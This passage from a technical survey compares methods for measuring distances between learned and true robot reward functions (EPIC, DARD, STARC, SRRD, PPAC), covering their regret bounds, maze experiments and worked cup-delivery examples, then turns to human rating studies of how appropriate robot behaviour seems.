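where r̄ is the average reward over all states. The EPIC distance is then the Pearson distance between two lists of three numbers, such as (0, −1, −3) for the person's w of 2 and (0, −1, −1.9) for a learned w of 0.9. The table gives each condition equal weight and adds the regret in the two rooms used earlier to compare learned weights.

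| Learned w | EPIC distance | Regret in the first room | Regret in the second room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.110 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.03 | 0.091 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.038 | 0 | 1 |
| 4.9 | 0.087 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.2 | 0.091 | 3 | 0 |

A robot that ignores closeness is clearly the furthest from the person's reward. Among the others, the distance predicts behaviour poorly in either room. Robots with learned values of 1.03 and 5.2 are equally far from the person's reward but make opposite mistakes, and the robot with a value of 1.5 is the nearest but still takes the wrong route in the second room. This is expected because the distance calculation uses no information about the routes in a room. An evaluator who already knows where the robot will work can do better by computing its regret there.

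The EPIC distance reflects the trade-off between time and closeness only if the comparison includes the time after the delivery, when the robot is penalised for neither. Without that time, each reward has only two values, −1 and −1 − w. Any two such rewards correlate perfectly as long as both weights are positive, so the EPIC distance is zero whether the learned w is 0.1 or 100.

Including the finished state also reveals the error that comparisons of equal-length clips could not detect, an extra 3 for every second of the run. If the learned reward adds the extra 3 only until the delivery, its values are 0, 2 and 0, and its distance from the true reward is 0.637. If it keeps adding 3 afterwards, the distance is correctly zero, because the robot then gains nothing by delaying.

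### Choosing and sampling the transitions

The evaluator compares the two reward functions on a set of transitions, and the coverage distribution specifies which transitions these are and how often each occurs. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, such as those recorded while a robot takes random actions.

In the cup example, the distance can be misleadingly small if the sample includes few seconds close to the person. With the rest of the sample split evenly between the other two conditions, the distance between the true reward and one that ignores closeness falls from 0.349 under equal weights to 0.18 when 1 per cent of the sample is close to the person, and to 0.06 when 0.1 per cent is. In the 0.1 per cent case, a robot with no regard for the person has a smaller distance than the robot with w = 0.9 did under equal weights. Samples taken from demonstrations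 have the same problem, because a considerate demonstrator spends very little time close to the chair.

The state and action distributions used for the averages in canonicalisation also need to be broad. An error in the reward for a single transition changes the average for its starting state, and through it the canonical values of other transitions. Gleave and colleagues show that an error of size λ in the step from x by action u to x′ changes the shaping applied to any transition by at most

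λ(1 + γp(x)) p(u) p(x′),

where p is the probability of drawing that state or action. In the two-state world, with only one action, this is 0.625λ. With 1,000 equally likely states and ten actions, it is about a ten-thousandth of λ.

In a small world, a computer can work out every average exactly. For a robot arm with continuous positions, Gleave and colleagues use samples:

1. Draw a batch of transitions from the coverage distribution.
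2. Draw a second batch of random actions and next states.
3. For each transition in the first batch, estimate m(s) and m(s′) by averaging the reward over the second batch.
4. Compute the canonical values of both rewards, leaving out the constant term, which does not affect the correlation.
5. Compute the Pearson distance over the first batch.

EPIC takes more than a billion reward evaluations with 32,768 samples in each of its two batches. Twenty-five comparisons on a simple task took under two hours at that size. With 4,096 samples per batch, they took 17 seconds, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals were no wider than 0.023. Training policies on the five rewards took over four hours with only three random seeds each. The second batch pairs states even if a robot could not get from one to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC therefore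 relies on learned rewards for transitions outside their training data, where they may be inaccurate.

*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) uses the EPIC distance to match a robot's previously learned skills to a new task. It reports that earlier work typically used EPIC for benchmarks and for evaluating learned rewards.

### A guarantee with large constants

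A small EPIC distance limits how much the person can lose. Let R_A be the true reward, R_B the learned one, and π_A and π_B their best policies. Gleave and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and actions,

G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ).

The left side is the regret of the learned reward's best policy under the true reward. On the right, D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. That distribution must cover the two policies well enough that, at any time in a run, neither policy makes a transition more than K times as likely as it is in the distribution. If either policy uses a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the guarantee doesn't apply. A uniform distribution always works, with K no larger than the number of states squared times the number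 of actions.

The factor of 16 is the product of three constants in the proof. For rewards in standard form, meaning canonical and scaled to the same size, the regret is at most 2K/(1 − γ) times their average absolute difference. That difference is at most twice the EPIC distance, which makes the factor 4. Converting back to the original reward multiplies the bound by the size of that reward's canonical form, which is at most 4‖R_A‖₂.

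For the two-state world, let the robot have two actions, going to x and going to y, so that K is 8. For the reward for staying put, the bound is

16 × 8 × 0.707 × 0.707 / 0.5 = 128.

No policy can earn more than 2 in this world, and a robot that starts in x and stays there has a regret of 2. The bound falls below 2 only when the distance is less than about 0.011, which requires a correlation above 0.9997. Real robots have far more states, so K can be much larger.

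*STARC* objects that the bound compares the loss with the size of the reward, ‖R_A‖₂, rather than with the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. The reward can be enormous even when that gap is small, so a loss that is small relative to ‖R_A‖₂ may be most of the gap. For example, writing the true reward in its shaped form, (0, 3, −4, −1), makes ‖R_A‖₂ and the bound 3.6 times as large but leaves the regret unchanged.

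*STARC* also notes that some of the theory no longer holds if canonicalisation and correlation use different distributions. The proof assumes that the state, action and next state in each transition of the coverage distribution are drawn independently of one another. In real runs, a robot's next position depends on its current one, so strictly speaking, the bound does not apply to coverage distributions made from runs, including those in the maze experiment below.

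The distance can still help predict regret when the guarantee is uninformative. In small random environments with 32 states, *STARC* found a correlation of 0.778 between EPIC and regret over 49,152 pairs of rewards. But a large distance doesn't prove that the robot will behave badly. If the environment moved the robot to a random state whatever it did, every policy would earn the same return and no error in the reward would matter. Gleave and colleagues observe that no distance between rewards can put a lower limit on regret in every environment.

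### Learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulation in which a small mass has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They knew the true reward and compared it with rewards from four learning methods:

- Regression learned from the true reward's numerical values.
- Preference learning used choices between short clips.
- Two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy and a reward together, learned from demonstrations. One version made the reward depend only on states, the other on states and actions.

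They also wrote a reward called Mirage to make the distance measures give misleading results. It matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

The coverage distribution came from random runs, expert runs, or mixed runs that switched between random and expert actions. The researchers then trained new policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall in a different place. The last two columns of the table give the average true return over nine seeds, and values nearer zero are better.

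| Reward | EPIC, random runs | EPIC, expert runs | EPIC, mixed runs | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
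| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Two of the four learned rewards are close to the true reward and train good policies, while the other two are far from it and train bad ones. Distance and regret also fell together during training as the rewards improved. Small differences in distance are a less reliable guide to how good the trained policy will be. With the wall moved, the preference reward trained a better policy than the regression reward and even than the true reward, presumably because it was easier to learn from.

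The adversarial rewards are the most relevant to a robot that learns from demonstrations. The policy trained alongside the states-only reward scored −5.43, almost as good as a policy trained on the true reward. A policy trained from scratch on the finished reward scored −27.3. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable for the steps the original policy took but not for those an untrained policy tries. An evaluator who looked only at the original policy would have approved a reward that cannot be used to train a new policy to do the task.

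The comparison between learning methods is not quite fair, because regression and preference learning used training data from the same kinds of runs as the coverage distribution, while the adversarial methods had only demonstrations and their own policy's attempts. However, the researchers gave the adversarial methods an advantage by keeping the best of five seeds according to the true return. The results are good evidence that the distance separates good rewards from bad ones here, but weaker evidence about which learning method is best.

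### Missing the mirage

On random runs, Mirage was closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.017) than any of the learned rewards, but the policy trained on it was about as bad as the worst of theirs. Random movement seldom reached the spot with the false reward, and the expert had no reason to go near it. On the expert's runs, Mirage's distance from the true reward was the same, within the error of the estimate, as the true reward's distance from itself. The distance was large (0.397) only on the mixed runs, which often got round the wall and then wandered away from the goal. The learned cup reward that ignored closeness behind the chair has the same kind of fault, which would not show up in runs that never go behind the chair.

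On random runs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the four learned rewards extended less than 1 per cent either side of the estimate. The interval for Mirage went from 0.003 to 0.035, which suggests that a few rare transitions had a large effect on the result. An evaluator who sees an interval this wide should look at those transitions and collect more like them. On the expert's runs, the interval would not have alerted an evaluator to a problem, because even its upper end was below 0.0001.

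Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC with four deliberately unsuitable coverage distributions. When they confined random runs to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward, which had trained nearly perfect policies, had an EPIC distance of 0.705 from the true reward. The adversarial reward that used states and actions, which had trained some of the worst policies, was closer, at 0.558. Gleave and colleagues write that EPIC's ranking of the rewards changed under only one of the four distributions, but their figures show that it also changed on runs that headed for the corner opposite the goal, where the two adversarial rewards swapped places.

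### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two alternatives of their own. Episode return correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the returns that two rewards give to the same complete runs. It needs no canonicalisation and does not use the rewards of impossible transitions. For the three cup routes, it is 0.30 for a learned w of 1.5, 0.49 for 1.03 and 0.51 for 5.2. These distances are much larger than EPIC's because the routes differ in how they trade time against closeness, which the rewards weight differently. They too fail to separate the robot with no regret in the first room from the one with a regret of 3.

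Shaping can distort ERC, as it can the trajectory alignment coefficient, when some deliveries start by the kettle and others by the door. If shaping adds huge potentials of opposite sign at the two places, any two rewards appear nearly identical when both use the same potentials, and opposite when one has the signs reversed. In a simulation with varying starting states, the ERC distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56, while the EPIC distance was less than 0.001.

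The other alternative, nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC), uses subtraction again. It searches all the scaled and shaped versions of one reward for the version closest to the other, then divides the distance between them by the distance from a reward that is zero everywhere. The search is hard in practice. NPEC gave the same two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.58, sometimes exceeded its theoretical maximum of 1, and took more than eight hours for 25 comparisons that EPIC could do in roughly 17 seconds.

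Both alternatives also depended more on coverage in the maze. The table shows the states-only adversarial reward's distance from the true reward as a multiple of the preference reward's distance.

| Distance | Random runs | Expert runs |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 8 | 5 |
| ERC | 22 | 1.5 |
| NPEC | 96 | 2 |

For a simulated one-legged robot, the EPIC distance between rewards for running and for backflips was about 0.71 whether or not both favoured the same direction of travel, while the ERC distance was smaller when they did. ERC is a sensible additional check on complete deliveries from one starting point, where its main weakness does not matter.

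### Without a true reward

Someone who wants to know whether a robot suits the person in the chair has no true reward to compare with. One substitute is a stand-in learned from a large amount of human data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in R_P is within ε of the true reward R, any other learned reward R̂ satisfies

D(R̂, R) ≤ D(R̂, R_P) + ε.

This is useful when the true reward exists but is slow to compute, since the evaluator can measure ε once and then reuse the stand-in. Nobody can measure ε directly for human preferences. The evaluator can test the stand-in on held-out choices, but a reward can pass that test and still be badly wrong, as in the feeding robot example.

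Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data. They argue that a larger group is more likely to be correct because several methods reached similar results. This is convincing only if the methods could have made different mistakes. Five algorithms trained on the same demonstrations, with the person always in the same blue chair, may all learn to avoid blue chairs and so form a close group. An evaluator would do better to compare rewards learned from different people in different rooms, and then examine the transitions on which they disagree. For the cup robot, those might be the seconds beside an empty blue chair, where a person could immediately say whether the robot should keep its distance.

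## Reward comparisons that account for what is physically possible

EPIC uses the values of a learned reward even on steps unlike any in its training data. For the cup robot, such a step might start beside the kettle and end, one second later, on the far side of the room. The learned value there is arbitrary and can distort the distance. When chance decides part of what happens, EPIC may also give a large distance between two rewards that rank every policy the same way in the robot's actual environment.

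### Averaging over steps the robot can take

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* replaces most of the random pairs with steps that the robot could actually take. Its measure, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), first transforms each reward:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here A is a random action, S′ is a state it could lead to from s, and S″ is a state it could lead to from s′. The Pearson distance then compares the two transformed rewards, as in EPIC. Each potential enters the formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so shaping still makes no difference. To draw S′ and S″, the evaluator needs a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. A simulator or a neural network trained on the robot's runs can serve as this model.

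The last term can still involve impossible steps, because S″ is one step from s′ but not necessarily from S′. Suppose a robot can move at most one metre per step and goes from metre 5 of a corridor to metre 6. S′ then lies between 4 and 6, and S″ between 5 and 7, so the last term may include the reward for moving from 4 to 7 in a single step. That move is impossible, but it is much closer to the training data than a jump from one end of the corridor to the other.

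The researchers tested DARD on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, and in the other, a robot arm had to reach a target. They used transitions from random actions to measure how far each reward was from the true reward, and then trained a policy on each one. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Reward | DARD, balls | EPIC, balls | Return, balls | DARD, arm | EPIC, arm | Return, arm |
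|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Regression trained on random pairs of states | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The shaped reward in the second row is equivalent to the true reward on every step the robot can take, yet EPIC assigns it a large distance from the true reward. Training the regression reward on random pairs of states cut its EPIC distance in the balls task from 0.690 to 0.014, which is good evidence that the impossible steps caused the high value. In the arm task, EPIC places the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although the preference reward's policy earned a return of 33,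 compared with 82 for the regression reward's. DARD ranks the two correctly, but its distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward are too close to indicate such a large difference in return.

The balls task is weaker evidence. The researchers deliberately gave the networks an input, the squared distance between s and s′, that made them vulnerable to impossible steps. Training on the true reward also produced the worst policy in that task, so its returns are a poor guide to reward quality.

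Replacing the true transition model with a learned one usually made little difference, except in the arm task with transitions from an expert. There, the regression reward's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143 and the preference reward's from 0.251 to 0.210, because small errors in the predicted states made the rewards look more accurate than they were.

DARD also works badly when all the steps available in a state earn nearly the same reward, which is common for robots that act many times a second. For the cup, the transformed reward reduces to

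γ(r(s′) − E[r(S′)]),

the reward of the state the robot reached minus the average reward of the states it could have reached. This is zero unless the robot could enter or leave the area around the chair, or complete the delivery, in a single step. Suppose that such steps make up 1 per cent of the sample and have transformed values of about 1 or −1. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct apart from a random error in each state, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its DARD distance from the true reward is then about 0.38, while its EPIC distance is about 0.04 if the robot's three conditions are equally common. DARD has removed most of the real variation in the reward and left the errors.

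### Outcomes that no policy can change

Suppose a coin toss decides the next state in the two-state world from the previous section, whatever the robot does. One reward gives 1 for arriving at x, and another gives 1 for arriving at y. Their canonical forms under EPIC are (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), so their correlation is −1 and their distance is 1, the maximum. But the robot arrives at each state half the time under every policy, and with γ = 0.5 its expected return is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 under either reward. DARD also gives a distance of 1, because its first term still depends on which state the coin toss picked.

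Similarly, if the floor were so uneven that the robot spilled a little from the cup in one second out of ten however it moved, a penalty of 1 per spill would rank the policies exactly as a penalty of 0.1 per second does. Replacing one penalty with the other is an example of what *STARC* calls S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for the possible next states but keeps their average the same for each state and action. In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other. EPIC and DARD allow for scaling and shaping but not redistribution.

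### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

*STARC* describes a family of distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, that allow for all three changes. The evaluator computes one in three steps:

1. Canonicalise each reward so that versions related by shaping or redistribution become identical.
2. Normalise the result by dividing it by its size, for example the square root of the sum of its squared values. If it is zero everywhere, leave it at zero.
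3. Measure the distance between the two normalised rewards.

The simplest way to do the first step is value-adjusted levelling:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)].

S′ is the state that action a actually leads to from s, and the average is over the possible outcomes. V^π(s) is the expected return from s under a fixed policy π, which can choose actions at random. The formula gives the gain or loss from taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start.

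In the coin-toss world, V^π is 1 in both states under either reward. The canonical value of every action is 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0, so the distance between the rewards is 0, as it should be. If the robot can choose its next state, the canonical forms are the same opposite lists as under EPIC, so the STARC distance between the rewards is 2, the maximum for this way of measuring size.

*STARC* proves two bounds on regret. Let G₁ be the expected return under the true reward and G₂ the expected return under the learned one, and suppose that the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. For any such pair of policies,

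G₁(π₁) − G₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max G₁ − min G₁) · d,

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. A small distance therefore limits how much the person can lose when the robot switches to a policy that the learned reward ranks higher. The other bound runs in the opposite direction. There is always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least L · (max G₁ − min G₁) · d, where L is another positive constant. Any distance with both properties is always within constant multiples of a STARC metric, which is why *STARC* claims that no substantial improvement is possible. The constants may be large, however, and the theorem says nothing about how well a distance works when one has to estimate it.

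The lower bound also doesn't mean that a robot with a large STARC distance will behave badly. A learned w of 4 and a true w of 2 both lead to route B in the first room. But the person minds A and C equally, while the learned reward ranks C well above A. A STARC metric counts this disagreement even though a fully trained robot would take neither route. Whether the disagreement matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an inferred reward must match a person's real intentions if it is used to understand their preferences, but not if it is used only to help a robot imitate them.

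The main experiment compared 223 measures in the small random environments where EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778. DARD's was 0.782, and value-adjusted levelling with the same way of measuring size and distance reached 0.856. Measuring both by absolute values instead of squares raised this to 0.873. Value-adjusted levelling beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of size and distance that the researchers tried, so its advantage doesn't depend on picking one particular combination. The choice can still greatly affect the correlation, which was only 0.052 for EPIC's canonicalisation with one combination.

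These environments somewhat favoured STARC because actions in them had uncertain outcomes, which is where redistribution matters. An arm whose movements are almost perfectly predictable should benefit less. The researchers also measured regret relative to the range of possible returns, as their theory defines it.

### Two theorems that appear to conflict

*STARC* states that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret, although Gleave and colleagues prove one. Both claims are correct because, as noted earlier, the two papers compare regret with different quantities.

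Suppose a door slams in half of all seconds, whatever the robot does, and each slam lowers the person's reward by 100. The robot can only choose whether to beep, and each second of beeping lowers the person's reward by 1. The learned reward scores the slams correctly but subtracts 1 for each second of silence instead of each second of beeping. The robot therefore beeps all the time, which is the worst it could do. Yet the EPIC distance between the two rewards is only 0.01, because nearly all the variation in both comes from the slams. Value-adjusted levelling averages out the slams, which leaves two opposite rewards with a STARC distance of 2.

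With γ = 0.5, the robot's regret is 2. This is below Gleave and colleagues' bound, which is about 91 if every run starts in the same state, so their theorem holds. If the penalty for each slam were 1,000, the EPIC distance would fall to 0.001, but the size of the reward would grow about tenfold and the bound would hardly change. *STARC* compares the regret with the difference between the best and worst possible returns, which is also 2. By that standard the robot does as badly as possible, even though increasing the slam penalty can bring the EPIC distance arbitrarily close to zero.

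The range of returns is usually the better comparison for judging a robot, because the robot isn't responsible for the door. But this comparison can exaggerate small losses. Someone who barely notices beeping has lost very little, even if beeping was the only thing the robot could affect. Reporting the absolute regret as well shows how small the loss is.

Gleave and colleagues' bound applies only to the best policies for the two rewards and depends on the coverage distribution. The STARC bound applies to any pair of policies, but only in the environment for which the evaluator computed the distance.

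*STARC* also criticises DARD, which has no proven bound on regret. In its counterexample, the robot moves through three states in a fixed cycle, whatever it does. Two rewards are zero on every possible step and differ only on impossible ones, yet their DARD distance is above zero. This result depends on comparing the transformed rewards on all combinations of states, including impossible ones. The DARD experiments compared rewards on transitions from actual runs, where these two would not differ. A more serious objection is that DARD's transformation is not a potential shaping, because its last term depends on s and s′ together, so the transformed reward may rank policies differently from the original.

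### When the environment may change

Gleave and colleagues deliberately left the dynamics out of EPIC, because a step that is impossible during training may become possible once the robot is in use. If someone repairs the robot in the coin-toss world so that it can choose its next state, the rewards for x and y lead to opposite behaviour. A user could have foreseen this from EPIC's distance of 1, but not from the STARC distance of 0. Likewise, a penalty per spill and a penalty per second are no longer equivalent after someone levels the floor.

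*STARC* replies that one can use the dynamics of the new environment. This works for a robot moving to a known building. A manufacturer whose robots will go into thousands of homes can't model each one, but it could compute the distance for a varied sample of homes and look at the worst results.

Many changes that matter to people don't affect the physics. If the state includes the chair's position, moving the chair changes the state but not how the robot moves. DARD can handle this if the sample includes many chair positions. EPIC's independence from the dynamics is more valuable when the robot gets faster wheels or a longer arm. Even then, the learned reward has to give meaningful values for the new steps, and the experiment with noise on impossible steps shows how the distance is affected when it doesn't.

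### Comparing rewards from an incomplete log

EPIC, DARD and STARC work best when the evaluator can ask for the reward of any step. Sometimes the evaluator has only a log of the steps a robot took and the reward for each. For example, a grid of ten by ten cells has 10,000 pairs of cells, but a robot that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 moves, so a log of its moves would lack most of the values that EPIC needs. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) introduces a distance designed for such logs.

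When steps are missing from the log, shaping no longer cancels. Nyanhongo and colleagues showed this in a world with eight states, where the original reward was always 1. They added shaping with random potentials of up to 20, which should not change the canonical value of a step. When the log was complete, EPIC's value for one step did not vary over 1,000 random sets of potentials. Its standard deviation was 2.84 when about a third of the steps were missing and 7.36 when about 77 per cent were missing.

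Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses a longer formula:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₃ is the set of all starting states in the log, and S₄ is the set of states that follow them. S₁ follows s′, S₂ follows s, S₅ follows S₁ and S₆ follows S₂. The first five averages use states that follow one another, so the log is likely to contain those steps. The last two combine states that may be far apart, but the log should contain some of the steps they use, because S₁ is a subset of S₄ and S₂ is a subset of S₃. As in DARD, the potentials cancel when no values are missing.

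Nyanhongo and colleagues prove limits on how much shaping can remain when steps are missing. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the limit is M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These figures may overstate SRRD's advantage because they divide the remaining shaping by Z times the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, which alone would produce a factor of two between their limits.

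The experiments are more persuasive. On two tasks with 20-by-20 grids, the researchers compared samples from a reward and from a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was zero. SRRD approached zero with fewer recorded steps than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did almost as badly as a comparison with no canonicalisation. But a measure that always returned zero would have passed this test, so it is also necessary to check that SRRD distinguishes between rewards that really differ.

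The researchers tested three distances, SRRD, EPIC and DARD, by using each to identify which of several agents had produced a given reward, based on the most similar rewards with known sources. On recordings of robot manipulation, with rewards learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, accuracy was 91.8 per cent with SRRD, 87.1 with EPIC and 86.3 with DARD. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward, and more accurate than DARD in 24. But identifying the source of a reward is different from identifying a preference. Two people who both want the robot to keep its distance may steer it in recognisably different ways, and a measure meant to compare their preferences should ignore those differences.

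SRRD also takes more computation than EPIC. With two batches of 4,096 samples each, EPIC needs on the order of 17 million operations, while SRRD and DARD need on the order of 69 billion. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their experiments because it requires a value function, and estimating one can take as long as the policy training that these distances are meant to avoid. This overstates the difficulty a little, because STARC needs the value of only one fixed policy, which the evaluator never has to improve. The evaluator can also compute that value in a different environment chosen to make the calculation easy.

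### Evaluating a reward from preferred and rejected runs

Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (2026), object that EPIC, DARD and STARC all need the true reward. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) needs only pairs of runs from the same starting state, each labelled with the better run. It assumes that all the preferred runs come from a single optimal expert and all the rejected ones from a single worse policy.

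The method first clones the rejected runs and estimates Q_E(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then acting as the expert would. It uses this estimate to shift the clone towards the expert in small steps. Each new policy is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(Â(s, a)/α),

where Â(s, a) is Q_E(s, a) minus its average under the current policy, and a larger α makes the steps smaller. The result is a series of policies that should run from worst to best. The evaluator simulates them all, ranks them by their return under the learned reward, and takes the rank correlation with the intended order as the score.

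Suppose the rejected cup runs take A and the preferred ones take B. The series then consists of policies that take B more and more often. A learned w of 0.9 makes B slightly worse than A, so the score is −1. Any w above 1 gives a score of 1, including w = 5.2, which would make the robot take C. The test can't detect that error because the series never includes C. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is reassuring only about behaviour the supplied runs cover.

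The experiments tested PPAC on finding a key and reaching a goal in a grid, and on a simulated running robot. For each task, they compared five rewards of decreasing quality. The table shows STARC distances, where lower is better, and PPAC scores, where higher is better.

| Reward | STARC, grid | PPAC, grid | STARC, running | PPAC, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.99 |
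| Shaped copy | 1.32 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for another goal | 1.66 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for another goal | 1.73 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Constant (grid) or random (running) | 1.60 | −0.94 | 1.89 | −0.93 |

PPAC ranked the rewards as intended on both tasks. The trajectory alignment coefficient was 1 for the first four rewards and −1 for the last. The comparison is not quite fair, because the coefficient was computed only on runs from a fully trained agent and a half-trained one, which even a mediocre reward can distinguish.

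In theory, the STARC distance of the shaped copy is zero. The estimates of 1.32 and 0.67 confirm a problem that *STARC* had already reported for a simulated arm, where the estimate for a shaped copy was 0.90 because estimation errors can only increase the distance. *STARC* described this as acceptable as long as the ranking was right, as it was in that experiment. In the running task, the ranking was wrong because the reward with a small bonus for another goal had a smaller estimated distance than the harmless shaped copy.

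A policy in the PPAC series can be worse than the one before it, although Wang and colleagues state that each one is better. Suppose that a short route has a penalty of 8 if the robot slows down at a doorway and 108 if it doesn't, while a long route has a penalty of 10. The expert takes the short route and slows down. The clone takes each route half the time and slows down at the doorway in only one of every 1,000 runs on the short route. With α = 100, one update makes the clone choose the short route slightly more often, because Q_E is calculated as if the clone will then slow down, which it still hardly ever does. Its average penalty rises from 58.95 to about 59.35. A smaller α would correct the behaviour at the doorway almost at once. The policies did improve steadily in the experiments, but an evaluator should check the order by asking people to compare a few runs from the series.

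The assumption about the expert can also fail. If the preferred runs all take A and the rejected ones all spill the cup, PPAC treats A as the ideal, even though the person would have preferred B.

### Choosing a measure

The choice depends mainly on what the evaluator has and on what might change after training.

| Situation | Measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Small simulated world with known dynamics | STARC, computed exactly | The result applies only to those dynamics |
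| Learned reward, good simulator, stable physics | DARD | Rewards that barely change from one step to the next |
| Physics may change, and the reward is reliable on unfamiliar steps | EPIC | Arbitrary values on impossible steps |
| Only a log of steps and their rewards | SRRD | Too few steps in common between the two logs |
| No true reward, but preferred and rejected runs and a simulator | PPAC | Behaviour that neither set of runs shows |

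Computing both EPIC and DARD is worthwhile when a simulator is available. If EPIC gives a large distance and DARD a small one, the two rewards probably differ mainly on steps the robot can't currently take. The evaluator can list the steps where the rewards differ most and decide whether any could become possible.

EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD all measure the distance to a reference reward, so they can't show whether the reference is right. If an engineer sets the reference w at 5.2 and the robot learns exactly 5.2, all four distances are zero, even though the robot takes route C past a person who wanted route B. Some theoretical results hold whatever the true reward is. For example, Skalse and Abate use STARC metrics to work out how far a demonstrator may depart from an algorithm's assumptions before the inferred reward becomes seriously wrong. But this still requires knowing how real people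 depart from those assumptions when they give demonstrations.

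## Asking people whether the behaviour is appropriate

If the robot takes route C and the person in the chair wanted route B, they will notice on the first delivery, even if they know nothing about rewards. A rating study collects such reactions so that an evaluator can compare them. People watch or meet the robot, then rate on a numbered scale how much they agree with statements about it. The study needs only the robot's behaviour, so it also works for a cloned policy.

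The main rating of interest here is perceived appropriateness, or how well people think the robot's behaviour fits its setting. Route A, for example, might be fine at a crowded party but rude in a sickroom.

### Choosing the judges

In the cup example, the obvious person to ask is the one in the chair, who has to put up with the closeness and the wait. The demonstrator knows what they intended to show, but someone who always hurries along route A may see nothing wrong when the robot does the same. People also don't always want what they demonstrate, as with the passengers who preferred a car that drove more cautiously than they did. A bystander can see the robot and the seated person together but doesn't have to put up with the closeness or the wait. Online viewers are the easiest to recruit, but they know only what the video shows.

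The wording has to make clear whose point of view raters should take. For *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026), 80 online participants watched overhead videos of a person following a robot. Their ratings were guesses at how competent the follower had found the robot. The raters for *SocNav1* (2019), a dataset of diagrams showing a robot among people, judged how much the robot disturbed the people in general. A rater judging route A this way might score it well because most of the people in the room were nowhere near the robot.

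An evaluator who can use only one kind of judge should choose people who will sit in the chair. With both, online viewers can rate more runs, if the two groups agree on a sample of runs that both have rated.

### Choosing what they see

Viewers can disagree about a movement because they saw it from different places. Participants in *Point of View* (2026) rated identical robot trajectories from overhead, from close by and from further away. Their ratings of how sociable and how disturbing the robot was differed significantly between the three views. An overhead video of route A shows the gap between the robot and the chair, but gives viewers little idea of how it feels when a robot carries a full cup past their elbow. If the evaluation is meant to capture the seated person's opinion, the video should be filmed from the chair.

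*ExpressMM* (Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a live demonstration instead of video so that people could judge the robot's physical presence, timing and closeness to a user. Twenty-three students watched a small wheeled robot with an arm follow a researcher around, hold a tool and give it back. But the robot was close to the researcher, not to the students, so they had to imagine working near it when they rated how comfortable they would feel, much as someone watching a video would.

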